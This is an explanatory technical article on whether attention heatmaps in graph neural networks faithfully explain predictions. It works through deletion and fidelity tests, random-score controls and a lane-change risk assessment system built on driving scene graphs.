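# Attention heatmaps on scene graphs and time steps as explanations of model predictions

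## What an attention map on a graph is and how it can be tested

A scene graph represents the objects in a scene as nodes and the relations between them as edges, each with a label such as "near" or "in lane". Software can build a scene graph from a camera image by detecting the objects, estimating their positions and applying rules to add the edges. For instance, a rule might add a "near" edge between two vehicles within a fixed distance of each other. A video yields a sequence of scene graphs, one per moment, in which edges appear and disappear as the objects move.

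Many neural networks that take such graphs as input compute attention weights, which are numbers that scale the contribution of a node, edge or time step to a sum inside the network. Researchers colour the graph or timeline by these weights and present the resulting attention map, or heatmap, as an explanation of the prediction. They interpret the nodes with the highest weights as the ones that most influenced the output. Whether this interpretation is correct depends on what the weights multiply and what the network does with the product afterwards.

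### From a traffic scene to a prediction

A simple example is a scene graph with three nodes: the car that carries the camera ("own car"), another car, and the lane. At first the cars are far apart, and the graph has two edges, one from each car to the lane. A second later the cars are close together, and a "near" edge joins them.

A graph neural network computes a vector, a list of numbers, for every node. At the start this vector may hold nothing but the object's type. The network then repeats a step that researchers call message passing, in which each node's vector combines with the vectors of its neighbours. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gave the step a form general enough to cover at least eight earlier models:

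$$m_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw}), \qquad h_v' = U(h_v, m_v)$$

Here $h_v$ is the vector of node $v$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{vw}$ holds the features of the edge between $v$ and $w$. The network learns the functions $M$ and $U$ in training. $M$ computes a message from each neighbour, and $U$ combines the sum of these messages with the node's old vector.

Suppose each node holds a single number, its speed: 10 for the own car, 4 for the other car and 0 for the lane. Each update adds the average of the neighbours' numbers to the node's own. At the first moment, the cars share no edge. After one round, the lane holds 7 and the cars still hold 10 and 4. After a second round, the own car holds 17. If the other car had been standing still, it would hold 15, so information has travelled from one car to the other through the lane. The lane's 7 after the first round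 comes entirely from the cars' speeds, so colouring the lane at that stage also highlights information about the cars.

To make a prediction about the whole scene, the network sums or averages the node vectors into one vector for the graph, a step called the readout. For a sequence of graphs, a recurrent network processes these graph vectors in order and updates a hidden state, a vector that accumulates information across time steps. A last layer turns the result into an output, such as the probability that a manoeuvre is risky.

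### Weights on edges, nodes and time steps

Attention can enter at any of these stages. In their survey of attention-based graph networks, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) fit almost all the mechanisms into one pattern: compute a score for each item, normalise the scores, and take a weighted sum. The scores are usually normalised with the softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to one.

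On edges, the weights replace the equal treatment of neighbours in message passing. The standard version is the graph attention network, which Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, defined as follows for a node $i$ and its neighbour $j$:

$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\left(a^{T}[W h_i \,\|\, W h_j]\right), \quad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}, \quad h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij} W h_j\Big)$$

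The learned matrix $W$ transforms every node vector. The sign $\|$ denotes joining two vectors end to end, and the learned vector $a$ reduces the joined pair to one number. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The softmax runs over the neighbours of $i$, including $i$ itself, and $\sigma$ is another nonlinear function. A layer usually runs several of these computations, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own $W$ and $a$. The layer concatenates their outputs, or averages them if it is the last layer. Veličković and colleagues thought that analysing the attention weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability", as it had in machine translation.

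Since the weights into each node add up to one, their size depends on how many neighbours the node has. A weight of 0.25 is average for a node with four neighbours and below average for a node with two. On a map of a whole scene, edges in a sparse corner will therefore look brighter than edges in a crowded junction, for reasons unrelated to the prediction. The weight from the lane to the car can also differ from the weight from the car to the lane, so a map that draws a single line between them combines two weights.

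On nodes, attention sits at the step that summarises the graph. Lee, Lee and Kang (2019), in *Self-Attention Graph Pooling*, compute one score per node:

$$Z = \tanh\left(\tilde D^{-1/2} \tilde A \tilde D^{-1/2} X\, \Theta\right), \qquad X_{out} = X_{idx} \odot Z_{idx}$$

$X$ stacks the node vectors, $\tilde A$ records which nodes share an edge (counting each node as joined to itself), $\tilde D$ rescales by the number of neighbours, and $\Theta$ is a learned vector. The formula is a round of message passing that gives each node a single score. The layer then keeps the highest-scoring nodes (the index $idx$), a fixed fraction of the total, and multiplies each remaining vector by its score. With tanh, the scores lie between −1 and 1 and need not add up to a fixed total. *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Knyazev, Taylor and Amer, 2019) instead uses a softmax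 and drops every node whose score is below a threshold.

We can conclude that a dropped node had no influence only if the scoring happens at the input, before any message passing. After message passing, the node's neighbours already carry some of its information. Knyazev and colleagues note that high scores have a similar problem in deep layers, where a node's importance stands for that of its whole neighbourhood, which makes the attention harder to interpret.

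On time steps, the weights combine the hidden states of the recurrent network. Yu, Malawade and colleagues (2020), in *Scene-Graph Augmented Data-Driven Risk Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Decisions*, use this form in a system that rates the risk of lane changes:

$$e_t = b(s_0, p_t), \qquad \beta_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \exp(e_k)}, \qquad q = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta_t\, p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the hidden state after step $t$, $s_0$ is a vector that the network derives from the last hidden state, $b$ is a learned scoring function, and the network passes $q$ to the remaining layers. The time-step weights have a problem similar to that of deep node scores. The hidden state at step 20 contains traces of steps 1 to 19, so a high weight at step 20 does not show that the decisive evidence arrived in that frame.

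### From numbers to colours

The map is easy to draw, but its appearance depends on the choice of colour scale. Yu and colleagues shade nodes from light yellow to red and time steps from white to red. If the scale runs from the lowest to the highest weight in each picture, weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 produce one vivid red node, even though the network weighted the three nodes almost equally.

A network with several heads and layers also produces many weights for the same pair of nodes, which have to be combined into one number to draw a single heatmap. In *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) average the heads within each layer and then multiply the layers' weight matrices together. The multiplication accounts for indirect routes between nodes. If the own car gives the lane a weight of 0.8 in layer two, and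 the lane gave the other car 0.6 in layer one, the route through the lane adds 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to the combined weight of the own car on the other car. Averaging the layers would lose that route. Averaging the heads can hide differences between them. A head with weights 0.9 and 0.1 and a head with weights 0.1 and 0.9 average to 0.5 and 0.5, the same result as two heads that each weight both nodes equally. None of these operations includes the vectors that the weights multiply.

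### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model's output depended on, and plausible if it matches what people expect or know about the domain. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing, insists on keeping the two separate and says that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be "the worst-case scenario" when legal consequences depend on it.

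Checking whether a map looks sensible is a test of plausibility, however the caption describes it. Suppose the map of the traffic scene shows both cars in red just before a collision. This would make sense to any driver, but the map would look just as sensible if the network's output had depended on the lane node, perhaps because most of the risky clips in the training data took place in one lane. A faithful map would then show the lane in red, which would look wrong to a driver but is what an engineer looking for faults would want to see.

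Faithfulness needs a different kind of check. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) requires the information in an explanation to be consistent with the behaviour of the underlying model. We can measure that behaviour by changing the input and observing how the output changes. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2022) make many slightly altered copies of the input, run the model on each copy in full and again with everything outside the explanation masked out, and average the difference between the two outputs. A larger average means a less faithful explanation.

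### Three nodes, worked through

Put the three nodes at the readout and give them softmax weights: 0.7 for the lane, 0.2 for the other car, 0.1 for the own car. Each weight multiplies its node's vector. What matters for the risk prediction is how far that vector points in the direction that raises the risk score, and we can write this as one number per node, its value. Let the values be 0 for the lane, 3 for the other car and 1 for the own car. The risk score is then

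$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.7$$

We now delete one node at a time and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, as a softmax does automatically when an item is removed. Without the lane, the weights become 0.67 and 0.33, and the score is 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33.

| Node | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Score after deletion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 2.33 | +1.63 |
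| Other car | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.125 | −0.575 |
| Own car | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.67 | −0.03 |

The heatmap would show a red lane and two pale cars. Weight times value gives a different order: the other car contributes six sevenths of the score, the own car the rest, and the lane nothing. The deletion column can support either order, depending on how it is sorted. Sorting by the size of the change gives the same order as the weights. Sorting by how far the score falls gives the order of the contributions, with the lane last because deleting it more than triples the score.

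A line of algebra shows why. With $w_j$ for the weight of a node, $v_j$ for its value and $s$ for the original score, deleting node $j$ changes the score by

$$\frac{w_j\,(s - v_j)}{1 - w_j}$$

Deletion therefore measures a node's value against the weighted average of all nodes rather than zero. The lane's value is below that average, and its large weight pulls the average down. The lane, though shown in red, therefore lowers the predicted danger, and a reader who takes it as the source of the danger is mistaken.

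A softmax weight is always positive, so it doesn't show whether a node raises or lowers the model's output. If the other car's value changes from 3 to −3, the model's score drops from 0.7 to −0.5, but the heatmap stays exactly the same. Attention scores from a tanh can be negative, but that doesn't help much, because each score multiplies a vector that may itself raise or lower the output, and later layers can reverse the effect.

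The example is easier than a real case in one respect, because it holds the other weights and values fixed when a node is removed. In a real network with message passing, removing the lane at the input changes the vectors of both cars before they reach the readout.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes or masks part of the input and measures how the output changes. For graphs, researchers usually report two numbers. Write $G$ for the graph, $S$ for the highlighted part and $P$ for the probability that the model gives to a class, either its original prediction or the correct label:

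$$\text{Fidelity}^{+} = P(G) - P(G \setminus S), \qquad \text{Fidelity}^{-} = P(G) - P(S)$$

averaged over many graphs. Fidelity+ removes the highlighted part and tests whether it was necessary, so a good explanation scores high. Fidelity− keeps only the highlighted part and tests whether it was sufficient, so a good explanation scores close to zero. Both are needed because of redundancy. If two nearby cars would each be enough for a "risky" output, deleting one of them changes little, while keeping only one of them preserves the prediction. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) also describes versions that count changes in accuracy instead of probability, which are less sensitive, and notes that continuous scores first need a cut-off or a ranking that turns them into a set of "important" parts.

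That cut-off matters a great deal, because a larger highlighted part scores better almost automatically. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that an "explanation" consisting of the entire graph scores perfectly on both measures. A fair comparison has to hold the size constant. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) does this by comparing methods at matched levels of sparsity.

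The three-node example also shows that keeping only one node can be a misleading test. The remaining node's weight becomes 1, so the score equals its value: 0 for the lane, 3 for the other car, and 1 for the own car. The original score was 0.7, so the own car is the best explanation by this test, with a gap of only 0.3. Yet it has the lowest weight, and deleting it hardly changes the score. It does well because its value happens to lie near the average. Results can also depend on whether the sign of the change counts. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), which defines the two measures for a graph at each time step, uses the absolute size of the change, which makes the lane the most necessary of the three nodes, while the signed formula makes it the least necessary.

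The best-known objection to deletion is that it creates inputs unlike those the model was trained on. A model learns from complete graphs, and its training doesn't determine its output on fragments. Zheng and colleagues use the example of MUTAG, a collection of molecules in which a small group of atoms, NO₂, makes a molecule likely to cause mutations. The correct explanation has two edges. Fidelity− requires giving the network only those two edges, which form a far smaller graph than any molecule it was trained on. A poor score may then reflect the unfamiliar input rather than a fault in the explanation. Traffic scenes have the same problem, because no training clip contained cars without a lane under them.

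To find out how much this matters, Zheng and colleagues took tasks with a known correct explanation and gradually damaged that explanation by removing some of the right edges and adding wrong ones. Fidelity+ should fall as the damage increases, giving a rank correlation near −1 between the two. Across four datasets and two types of network, the correlation was positive in four of the eight cases, so worse explanations tended to score higher. On MUTAG it was −1.00 for one network type and −0.19 for the other. To keep the altered graphs close to ordinary ones, they propose deleting fewer edges. They remove each highlighted edge with a probability of only 10 per cent, or for Fidelity− keep about 90 per cent of the other edges, and average the results over many random draws. With this change, the correlation for Fidelity+ was −0.99 or lower in seven of the eight cases, while in the eighth all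 the fidelity measures failed.

*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) tests sufficiency on sampled subgraphs that contain the highlighted part and some of its surroundings, rather than on the highlighted part alone. According to the review in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026), GInX-Eval retrains the model on graphs with parts missing. The model is then tested on the kind of graph it was trained on, but the result describes the retrained model rather than the one that produced the heatmap. The same review reports that measures of faithfulness are not interchangeable, and that researchers have constructed explanations that score well without explaining the model.

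"Delete" can mean several things. In the example, setting the lane's value to zero while leaving all weights in place changes nothing, whereas removing the lane more than triples the score. Knyazev and colleagues note a related effect in real networks, where a node with all its features at zero still influences its neighbours because the next layer adds a constant to every node still in the graph. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) concludes that no single definition of a missing input fully captures a model's internal behaviour. Readers therefore have reason to check how each deletion was done, and to trust a result more if it holds under a second method.

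This is also a reason to compare an attention map with a random control. In tests on nine real-world datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found that randomly chosen edges did as well as established explanation methods on faithfulness, and sometimes better. A deletion score for an attention map therefore means little without the score of a random map of the same size. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison in its benchmark, where the interpretation test measures whether the highlighted parts support the prediction better than random ones do.

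### Comparison with other attribution methods

Another way to check a heatmap is to compare it with an attribution method, a procedure that scores inputs by their contribution to the output. The simplest is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Integrated gradients average this rate along a path from a neutral baseline input to the actual one. Shapley values average the effect of adding an input over all possible orders of adding the inputs. If attention and an established method rank the nodes alike, that seems to support the attention map. Researchers also used this comparison in the dispute over attention in text classifiers.

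How much it counts depends on the method. In the three-node example, with the weights held fixed, the gradient of the score with respect to each node's value is the attention weight, so raising the lane's value by 1 raises the score by 0.7. The heatmap would therefore agree perfectly with the gradients. Multiplying the gradient by the value, which is also common, gives the contribution column, where the lane scores zero. Whether the heatmap passes depends on which of these methods is used, and many readers would not notice that choice.

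Attribution methods, against which attention maps are compared, may also be less reliable on graphs than elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that integrated gradients, which have a good record for faithfulness on image models, are less faithful on graph networks, and they trace the problem to the edges. In a network with two or more rounds of message passing, information from a distant node has to cross several edges. If it crosses two, removing either edge blocks the message, and so does removing both. Separate scores for the two edges can't add up correctly in all three cases, yet these attribution methods score each edge separately. The problem is milder for node features when the edges are fixed, because the networks that Wang and colleagues analyse respond linearly to small enough changes. Agreement between an attention map and an attribution method is therefore weak evidence on edges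 and somewhat better evidence on nodes. If the two disagree, either at least one is wrong about the model or they measure different things, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

### Comparison with a known answer

If researchers design the task themselves, they know which nodes matter. Knyazev and colleagues generated random graphs with red, green and blue nodes and trained networks to count the green ones. Correct attention for this task puts equal weight on every green node and none on the others. They scored the attention maps by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen relevant node gets a higher weight than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Guessing scores 50 per cent and a perfect ranking scores 100.

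When the networks learned their attention from the counting task alone, the average AUC was between 67 and 79 per cent, depending on the variant. It varied widely between training runs, mostly because of the attention's random starting values. Networks that received the correct attention as an extra training target reached more than 99 per cent. Knyazev and colleagues also got more than 99 per cent from networks without attention, using a deletion score that records the change in the output when each node is removed in turn. One variant that learned its attention from the counting task alone counted correctly on every ordinary test graph, but its average AUC was 79 per cent. The two figures cover somewhat different inputs, because the AUC also includes larger graphs and graphs with unfamiliar colours, where that variant mostly failed. Still, good accuracy on familiar data did not guarantee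 that the attention was on the right nodes.

The weakness of this test is that the known answer describes the task, and a network may solve the task some other way or not solve it. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work on this mismatch between the pattern the designers planted and what the network uses. A second task in the study by Knyazev and colleagues shows how it can arise. The networks had to count triangles, and their inputs included each node's number of neighbours, which offers another cue. The deletion scores reached an AUC of only 77 to 79 per cent, but the networks they were computed for gave the right count on just 46 to 66 per cent of the ordinary test graphs. If a network has not learned to find triangles, a faithful map of it should not highlight them, so a low AUC is not evidence against the map.

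Real traffic scenes have no planted answer to check a heatmap against. The nearest substitute is to have people mark the objects that made a scene dangerous and check whether the heatmap highlights the same ones. This comparison measures plausibility.

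## Lane-change risk on driving scene graphs

Yu and colleagues' lane-change system labels a video clip as safe or risky, with attention on both the objects and the time steps. Its attention map is only an illustration, because they drew it for one clip and did not check it by changing the model or the input.

### From video frame to risk label

The system predicts subjective risk, which is the danger a person perceives rather than the statistical chance of an accident. Annotators rated each clip from −2 (safest) to 2 (riskiest), and a clip counted as risky if its average rating was above zero. Most of the clips came from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and the largest set has 1,043 of them. Another 571 came from recordings of real driving.

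The software that builds the scene graphs estimates the objects' positions from a top-down projection of the camera image. A second version of the system uses the true positions from the simulator. Edges between objects represent five distance relations: "Visible" (within 25 feet), "Near" (16), "Very Near" (10), "Super Near" (7) and "Near Collision" (4). Each pair gets only one of these. Objects within 16 feet of each other also get a direction relation, such as "Front_Left". An "isIn" edge connects each vehicle to the left, middle or right lane, or to two lanes while it crosses the line between them.

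Each node starts with its object type and nothing else, so two passing cars start with identical vectors. Speed and colour never enter the graph, and everything about where a car is sits in its edges. The message passing therefore has to treat the relations differently, and it does so with a separate learned matrix $\Phi_r$ for each relation $r$:

$$h_v^{(l)} = \Phi_0\, h_v^{(l-1)} + \sum_{r} \sum_{u \in N_r(v)} \frac{1}{|N_r(v)|}\, \Phi_r\, h_u^{(l-1)}$$

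$N_r(v)$ is the set of neighbours that relation $r$ connects to node $v$. The layer averages the neighbours' vectors within each relation and sums the results across relations, so a car at "Near Collision" distance can affect its neighbour differently from a car that is "Visible". After one to three such layers, the network concatenates each node's initial vector with its vectors from every layer.

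Next, the node attention keeps the nodes with the highest scores $\alpha$ (half of them in the best-performing version) and multiplies each of their vectors by $\tanh(\alpha)$. Yu and colleagues tried two ways of computing the scores. TopkPool multiplies each node's vector by one learned vector, so the score depends on that node's vector alone. SAGPool, the self-attention pooling of Lee and colleagues, adds a round of message passing, so the score also depends on the neighbours' vectors. The network then adds up the remaining node vectors to get one vector for the frame.

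The frame vectors pass in order through an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its hidden state keeps and forgets. The temporal attention weights $\beta$ combine its hidden states into a single vector. A second LSTM and a few final layers turn this vector into probabilities for "safe" and "risky".

### The published map

The clip on the map has 36 weighted time steps and shows the ego car colliding with a yellow car. The temporal weights rise between frames 19 and 32 and are highest in frames 33 and 34, immediately before the collision. The scores of the two cars are low in the first few frames, but by the last few they are much higher than those of any other node.

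Yu and colleagues write that this example "clearly demonstrates our model's capability to pinpoint the critical factors" behind its decision. They call better explainability the main benefit of attention and expect such maps to help engineers debug rare cases and to improve people's trust in the system.

The map is plausible, since a driver would pick out the same two cars and the same moment, but a single clip can't show that the pattern is related to danger. The function that scores each time step compares that step's hidden state with a vector derived from the last hidden state, so it could have learned to favour late steps whatever happens in the clip. Maps of safe clips, or of clips in which the danger comes early and passes, would help settle this. Yu and colleagues also report that the scores of the two cars grew in proportion to the scene's overall risk. But the annotators and the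 model give only one rating per clip, so the frame-by-frame risk in that comparison is a human impression of the video.

In *RAIST*, Suman and Bera (2020) propose a more direct way to find the risky road user: remove each one in turn and check which removal most shifts the model's output from "Stop" towards "Go".

### What the accuracy figures measure

Yu and colleagues measured how attention affects accuracy. They used the 1,043 simulated clips with true positions, training on 70 per cent, testing on the rest and averaging the results over ten random splits. The AUC measures how well a model ranks risky clips above safe ones.

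| Node attention | Combining the time steps | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain average | 0.910 | 0.960 |
| TopkPool | Plain average | 0.886 | 0.930 |
| SAGPool | Plain average | 0.937 | 0.968 |
| None | LSTM, last hidden state only | 0.943 | 0.977 |
| None | LSTM, temporal attention | 0.950 | 0.977 |

Each test set has about 313 clips, so SAGPool's gain of 2.7 percentage points amounts to about eight clips, and the 0.7 points from temporal attention to about two. The results don't include a measure of variation across the ten splits, so it is hard to tell whether a difference of two clips is more than chance. In a version of the network without message passing, temporal attention raised accuracy only from 0.867 to 0.868.

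Yu and colleagues reasonably attribute the small effect to how they prepared the clips. They had already cut the frames unrelated to the lane change, which temporal attention would have given little weight. Unfortunately, this also removed a chance to test the map, because they could otherwise have checked whether $\beta$ was low on those frames.

Even a large gain in accuracy would not show that the map is faithful. SAGPool could help because it drops distracting nodes, because it rescales the ones it keeps, or because its scoring step adds another pass over each node's neighbours. Accuracy would rise in each case, so the 0.937 figure cannot be used to tell them apart. The map also comes from a model with both kinds of attention, and no row of the table covers that model.

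The TopkPool result is more informative because this form of node attention made the network worse than having none, yet it still scores every node, and a heatmap of those scores could look as vivid as the published one. Yu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drop: TopkPool ignores a node's relations when it computes the score, and its random starting values can have a large effect on the result. The first reason is only partly convincing, because a round of message passing has already put information about the relations into the node vectors. They cite the colour-counting experiments of Knyazev and colleagues for the second. In those experiments, accuracy across all the test graphs came close to 100 per cent only when the attention was almost perfect, and no network recovered from badly initialised attention, even in longer training runs. If the same holds for driving scenes, a node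 map partly reflects the random starting values.

### Why a bright frame may report an earlier one

Yu and colleagues describe a frame with a higher temporal weight as contributing more to the final decision, but $\beta$ weights hidden states, which carry traces of earlier frames. A toy recurrent network shows how far the weight on a state can differ from the weight on a frame. Let its hidden state be a single number that keeps 90 per cent of its previous value and adds the new input:

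$$p_t = 0.9\, p_{t-1} + x_t$$

Suppose the clip has five steps and only one event, of size 1, at step 2. By step 5 the state still holds $0.9^3 = 0.729$ of it. Now let the temporal attention put a weight of 0.8 on step 5 and 0.05 on each of the others. The weighted sum $q = \sum_t \beta_t p_t$ can be rewritten as a sum over the inputs, which gives the weight that each input really has:

$$q = \sum_{s} w_s\, x_s, \qquad w_s = \sum_{t \ge s} 0.9^{\,t-s}\, \beta_t$$

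| Step | Input $x$ | Hidden state $p$ | Weight on the state, $\beta$ | Weight on the input, $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The heatmap would show one red bar at step 5, where nothing happened. The state at step 5 supplies 81 per cent of $q$, but everything in that state came from step 2, and without the event at step 2 $q$ would be zero. The last column is nearly constant, so the network treats the inputs at the two steps nearly alike, even though $\beta$ is sixteen times as large at step 5 as at step 2.

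How misleading the heatmap is depends on how much of its state the network keeps at each step. If it kept only 10 per cent, the input at step 5 would count about fourteen times as much as the input at step 2, and the heatmap would be roughly right. In an LSTM, the gates change this percentage at every step and for each component of the hidden state, so a reader can't work out the percentage from $\beta$.

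The accuracy table suggests that the memory in the lane-change system is long. The version without temporal attention passes on only the last hidden state, yet it reaches 0.943, against 0.950 with attention. Anything it uses from earlier frames must be stored in that state. We could describe this version as a network with a weight of 1 on the last step and 0 on all the others, so its heatmap would be the same for every clip. The accuracy figures are not conclusive evidence of long memory, because the last frame alone may be enough in a clip that ends in a collision. Rerunning the model with the early frames blanked would show whether it relies on them.

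The peak at frames 33 and 34 therefore has at least two possible explanations. The model may have responded to the cars almost touching, or to something around frame 20, such as the ego car crossing the lane line, with information about it still in the hidden state thirteen frames later.

### What a node score means after message passing

Yu and colleagues cite Knyazev and colleagues for the view that attention-based pooling makes predictions easier to explain, but that claim covers only pooling at the input layer. The lane-change system runs two layers of message passing before pooling, and SAGPool adds a third round before it scores the nodes. A node's score can therefore depend on objects up to three edges away, and a driving scene may have few objects farther away than that.

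Cars of the same type start out identical, so any difference between their scores comes from their edges or from those of the nodes around them. The yellow car's high score may therefore reflect its "Near Collision" edge to the own car. A node map can only show this edge by colouring both cars, so a reader sees two dangerous objects when the network may have used a single relation between them.

The scores also don't reflect motion. The network computes them from one frame's graph at a time, before the LSTM, so two frames with the same graph get the same scores. A car standing next to the ego car in a traffic jam can have the same edges as a car about to hit it, and its node would then be just as red. Any distinction the system makes between the two situations happens in the LSTM, so the node map doesn't show it.

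The distance rules also affect the colours. When a car directly ahead closes from 15 feet to 11, it stays within "Near", and as long as no other edge changes, every score in the graph stays the same. At 10 feet the relation becomes "Very Near" and the scores can jump. So when the scores of the two cars rise as they approach each other, part of the pattern comes from thresholds that Yu and colleagues chose because they expected closeness to matter. The message-passing formula may add to this because it sums one term for every relation a node has, and a car gains a distance relation at 25 feet and a direction relation at 16. The extra terms in a nearby car's vector can raise its score whether or not the network has learned anything about danger.

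Even the order of the scores can mislead. Take four nodes with scores of 0.02, −1.5, −2.0 and −2.2, of which the network keeps half:

| Node | Score $\alpha$ | Kept? | Multiplier $\tanh(\alpha)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | Yes | 0.02 |
| B | −1.5 | Yes | −0.91 |
| C | −2.0 | No | – |
| D | −2.2 | No | – |

Node A has the highest score and would be the reddest on the map, but the network shrinks its vector to 2 per cent of its size. Node B's vector enters the sum at almost full strength, with its sign reversed. The ranking and the multipliers agree only if the nodes that the network keeps have positive scores, and the map's colours do not show whether they do.

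Unlike softmax weights, these scores don't fall just because another object appears, so we can compare a node's colour between frames. The selection step partly undoes this advantage because the network keeps a fixed share of the nodes. If the scene contains two more parked cars, the network keeps one more node.

### Do learned scores beat random ones?

Replacing the node scores with random numbers and retraining the network is a blunt test of whether the scores matter. If accuracy stays the same, the information in the scores wasn't necessary for the prediction, and a heatmap of them explains little.

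Mesquita, Souza and Kaski ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Rethinking pooling in graph neural networks* (2020). In networks that shrink a graph by merging nodes into clusters, they replaced the sensible clusters with arbitrary ones, either by grouping nodes that share no edge or by assigning nodes at random. Accuracy barely changed. On NCI1, a collection of chemical compounds, a standard clustering method reached 80.1 per cent, and the version that grouped unconnected nodes reached 80.2. On the same data, DiffPool scored 76.9 per cent with learned clusters and 76.8 with random ones.

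Mesquita and colleagues attribute this to the message passing before pooling. After a few rounds, the nodes of a graph have such similar vectors that it hardly matters how the network groups them. With only one round, most of the networks became less accurate and the choice of clusters began to matter. On a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was 89.1 per cent with clusters of neighbouring nodes and 81.0 per cent with clusters of unconnected nodes. If node vectors are nearly alike, scores computed from them will be too, and the colour scale will magnify small differences. The lane-change system partly avoids this by attaching each node's starting vector to the later ones, which keeps cars and lanes distinguishable.

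These results don't settle the question for SAGPool or TopkPool, neither of which was in the experiment. A clustering method merges nodes, so every node still contributes something, even when the clusters are random. SAGPool and TopkPool discard nodes. Bianchi and Lachi (2023), in *The expressive power of pooling in Graph Neural Networks*, raise this objection and add the missing control, a version of TopkPool that draws its scores from a normal distribution. They tested it on a synthetic task, EXPWL1, in which each graph encodes a logical formula and the network has to tell whether the formula can be satisfied. They also ran it on thirteen standard datasets. The networks kept only a tenth of the nodes. A selection of the results, as accuracy in per cent with the standard deviation:

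| Dataset | SAGPool | TopkPool | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXPWL1 (logical formulas) | 79.5 ± 9.6 | 67.9 ± 13.9 | 62.8 ± 1.8 |
| NCI1 (compounds) | 79.1 ± 3.0 | 72.6 ± 3.1 | 69.1 ± 3.3 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 77.9 ± 2.8 | 74.4 ± 4.7 | 69.8 ± 1.0 |
| COLLAB (research networks) | 78.1 ± 1.8 | 77.9 ± 2.1 | 68.8 ± 1.6 |
| PROTEINS | 75.2 ± 2.7 | 73.2 ± 2.7 | 74.6 ± 4.2 |
| REDDIT-B (online discussions) | 84.5 ± 4.4 | 87.4 ± 3.5 | 84.5 ± 1.9 |
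| IMDB-B (film actors) | 71.0 ± 4.0 | 70.9 ± 3.3 | 71.6 ± 3.6 |

On the thirteen standard datasets, SAGPool did better than random scores on eight, equally well on one and worse on four. It led by eight to ten points on NCI1, Mutagenicity and COLLAB. Most of the other differences are smaller than the spread between runs. Random scores had their largest lead on a set of enzymes, 62.1 against 41.6 per cent, but this may be a mistake, because 62.1 ± 5.0 also appears for random clustering. On EXPWL1, SAGPool was well ahead of random selection, but a network that kept all its nodes got 99.3 per cent, so selecting nodes by learned scores still discarded much of the information the task needed.

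Learned scores thus help on some datasets and have no measurable benefit on others, and we can't tell which kind of dataset we have from good accuracy alone. A SAGPool network with 71 per cent accuracy on IMDB-B would produce node maps that look as meaningful as those on NCI1, even though it would have done equally well with random scores.

Learned scores may or may not beat random node selection on driving scenes. *SpaPool* (2025) reports that its method, which merges nodes, did better than TopkPool on datasets with around 30 nodes per graph, and suggests that in small graphs each node is too important to drop. If so, dropping nodes at random should noticeably hurt predictions, and learned scores could do better. *A Comprehensive Graph Pooling Benchmark* (2024) raises the different risk that in weakly connected graphs, selection by score may leave out nodes with many neighbours. In a driving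 scene, the lanes can be such nodes.

Yu and colleagues compared SAGPool with TopkPool and with no pooling, but not with random scores. Testing random scores would need only a small change to their code. If random scores also reached 0.937, the node map would explain little about the model's predictions. A clear drop would show that the model uses information in the scores, but not whether the colours on any particular clip are right.

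### The same kind of map in later work

The same laboratory soon released its methods as an open-source tool, with attention maps as a standard feature. *ROADSCENE2VEC* (Malawade, Yu and colleagues, 2021) presents these maps, along with top-down views and colours for object types, as visualisations that "enable users to interpret their results easily". The top-down views and colours display the input, so a user can check them against the video. A user can't check an attention map this way, because it is meant to describe the model.

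Two years later, *RS2G* (Wang, Malawade and colleagues, 2023) replaced the distance rules with learned edges. Its network scores every pair of objects for each of several relation types, using an attention mechanism borrowed from the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Attention therefore helps to decide which edges the graph has, before anyone draws a heatmap on it. On risk assessment, the network beat the rule-based graphs by 4.47 per cent on average. However, the learned relations have no names. With the older graphs, a reader who sees a car coloured red can look up that it had a "Near Collision" edge. Without such labels, it is difficult to judge whether a heatmap is even plausible.

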